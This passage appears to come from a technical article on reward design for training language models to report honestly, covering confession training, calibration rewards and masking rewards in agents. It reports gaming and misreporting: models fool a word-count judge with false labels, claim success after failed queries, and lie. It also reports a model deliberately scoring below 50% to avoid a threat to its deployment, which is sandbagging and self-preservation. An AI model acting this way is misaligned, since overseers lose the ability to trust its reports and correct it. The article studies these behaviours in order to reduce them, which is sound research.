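| Query fails, account claims success | 0 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.50 |

With the summed reward, training makes the false account more likely because the rollout scored above average. GDPO would do the same, with an advantage of 0.37 before the batch step. If each reward goes to its own segment, the false account gets an advantage of −0.50. The cheating query still gets a positive advantage, which only a better task verifier could prevent.

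In general, if a share $p$ of the group earns the task reward and a share $h$ earns the honesty reward, the dishonest success scores $1-(p+h)$ above the average. Summing the rewards therefore reinforces the dishonest account whenever $p+h$ is below 1. A rollout that failed and admitted it would also total 1, so it would get the same advantage as the dishonest success.

If the task verifier never reads the account, however, the task reward only adds noise to the account's update, and training still favours honesty on average. It does so less reliably when groups are small. If the policy lies about 90% of its cheats, a group with four cheats has a 66% chance of containing no honest account of cheating. The task reward does create an incentive to lie if the account can change the task score, for example because a judge accepts a claim of success or the developer deducts points for anything the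 policy admits in its account.

Summing rewards can also create a bad incentive when the answer affects both of them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, had a model solve a problem and then state its confidence. The correctness reward updated only the reasoning and answer. A second reward updated only the stated confidence, and was highest when that confidence matched a blend of the response's own correctness and its group's success rate.

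With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy on five maths benchmarks. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258.

A simplified example shows how adding the two rewards could reduce accuracy. Suppose the confidence reward is minus the gap between the stated confidence and the response's correctness, and the developer adds it to the correctness reward with equal weight. A response that states a confidence of 0 then earns $1-1=0$ if it is right and $0-0=0$ if it is wrong, so a policy that states 0 gains nothing by being right. The mask removes this problem by not applying the confidence reward to the reasoning.

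### Training a model to confess

OpenAI applied the same separation to a longer report. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when a system message requests one. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.

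A separate reward model scores how complete the confession's list is, how accurate its assessment is, and how well it covers the uncertainties. The method needs no label showing whether the answer complied. This reward applies only to the confession, and the confession does not affect the answer's reward.

A model that cheated therefore keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line through which the model can turn itself in. Suppose a cheat has earned 1 point, and the model earns 1 more if the judge accepts its confession or denial. If the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time and false denials 50% of the time, the expected total is 1.9 points for confessing and 1.5 for denying. If the model lost its task point by confessing, the totals would be 0.9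 and 1.5, and training would favour denial.

The example assumes that the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues think this is likely because a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. They expect the most blatant misbehaviour to be the easiest to confess convincingly. A confession reward that also trained the answer could therefore favour blatant misbehaviour, which is another reason to apply it only to the confession.

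OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

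This is good evidence that learning to cheat in the answer does not have to make the confession less honest. It is weaker evidence that the confession reward caused the improvement, because the model might have become better at recognising its own cheating anyway. A run with the same task training but no confession reward would help separate the two explanations.

OpenAI also tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from its training tasks. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. A model with the same figure that misbehaved in only 10% of cases would have failed to confess in nearly half of them.

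*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the research, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. It also breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact.

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

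The figures add up to only 95.3%, but they suggest that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also falsely confessed after about a fifth of its answers that had no hallucinations.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used a different method to train models to reveal hidden behaviours that researchers had given them. A control model without such a behaviour falsely confessed to specific, harmful-sounding goals.

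According to OpenAI, nearly all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed. Confessions also don't prevent misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

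In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since most confessions were already accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often marked an instruction as violated instead of saying it was unsure. The trained model could be checking more thoroughly rather than being more honest.

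Training worsened results on one test, in which the model could avoid a threat to its deployment by deliberately scoring below 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. Barak and colleagues also note that a confession may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In their tests, a second model was often worse at detecting certain behaviours from the confession than from the first model's written reasoning. However, many of these tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to report.

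### Interference through shared weights

A confession with its own reward still comes from the same weights as the rest of the response. Researchers at Anthropic published a less encouraging test in November 2025, using models they had trained or prompted to lie. They trained the models to be honest in a marked block of output, but the models still lied there about the same facts. Training honesty only in this block worked no better than training ordinary answers to be honest and adding the block afterwards.

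One possible reason for the different results is that OpenAI trained confessions on the same word-count task where the model was learning to cheat. Anthropic's honesty training didn't cover the facts the models lied about, so honesty had to carry over from other subjects.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, tested the effect of shared weights more directly. Their agents answer questions with the help of a search engine, and the reward for the final answer applies to every token they write. Li and colleagues froze the original model and added two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters. One is active while the agent writes a search query and the other while it writes anything else, so no trainable weight is updated on both kinds of text.

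Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 39.9% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks with separate adapters, compared with 33.6% with ordinary training. A single adapter with the same total capacity did about as well as ordinary training, so the extra weights don't explain the gain.

The gain from separate adapters is better evidence of interference than the angle between the gradients for reasoning and searching. Li and colleagues attribute the interference to these gradients being nearly perpendicular, but a small step along one of two perpendicular gradients barely changes the other objective. At most, the two objectives slow each other's progress when each update has a fixed length. Dividing the update equally between the two directions then gives each objective about 71% of the progress it would make alone.

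*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the shared weights and combined a mask with gradient surgery. Its agents earn one reward for reasoning and another for tool calls. Like the robot method of Munn and colleagues, the surgery removes the conflicting part of a gradient, but it does this to both rewards' gradients. Out of 95 test tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 15 before training, 21 after training with the mask alone, 23 with surgery alone and 25 with both. These are single runs, and the standard error of each count is about four tasks, so the differences between the three trained versions could be due to chance.

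### Useful pressure that a mask removes

The masks in *MCPDisCo* also block useful feedback, because the reward for correct tool calls never reaches the reasoning before them. The reasoning is instead rewarded for using keywords from the question and for having consecutive sentences with similar meanings. Du and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure checks the logic. An agent could therefore lose reward for reasoning that leads to the right tool but uses few keywords, and gain reward for fluent reasoning that leads to the wrong tool.

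This loss is smaller for a confession or a statement of confidence, which comes after the answer and can't have helped to produce it. Reasoning comes before the answer and is mainly meant to improve it. Rewarding only the final output can therefore also change the reasoning a model writes, and developers often want this effect.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relied on this effect by using the opposite mask. They trained models without reference answers, rewarding each response according to how many others in its group gave the same answer. A policy can exploit this reward by giving one popular answer to every question, and models trained without a mask eventually converged on the same answer across whole batches.

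Ye, Zhang and colleagues therefore masked the answer's tokens so that the reward updated only the reasoning and formatting. With their method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, close to the 43.9% it reached when training used the correct answers. Ordinary majority voting reached 41.4% at its best checkpoint, before any collapse. Their method also used a more gradual reward, so the mask may not account for the whole gain over majority voting. The mask doesn't remove the incentive to agree with the group, since the policy can still learn to write reasoning that leads to a popular answer.
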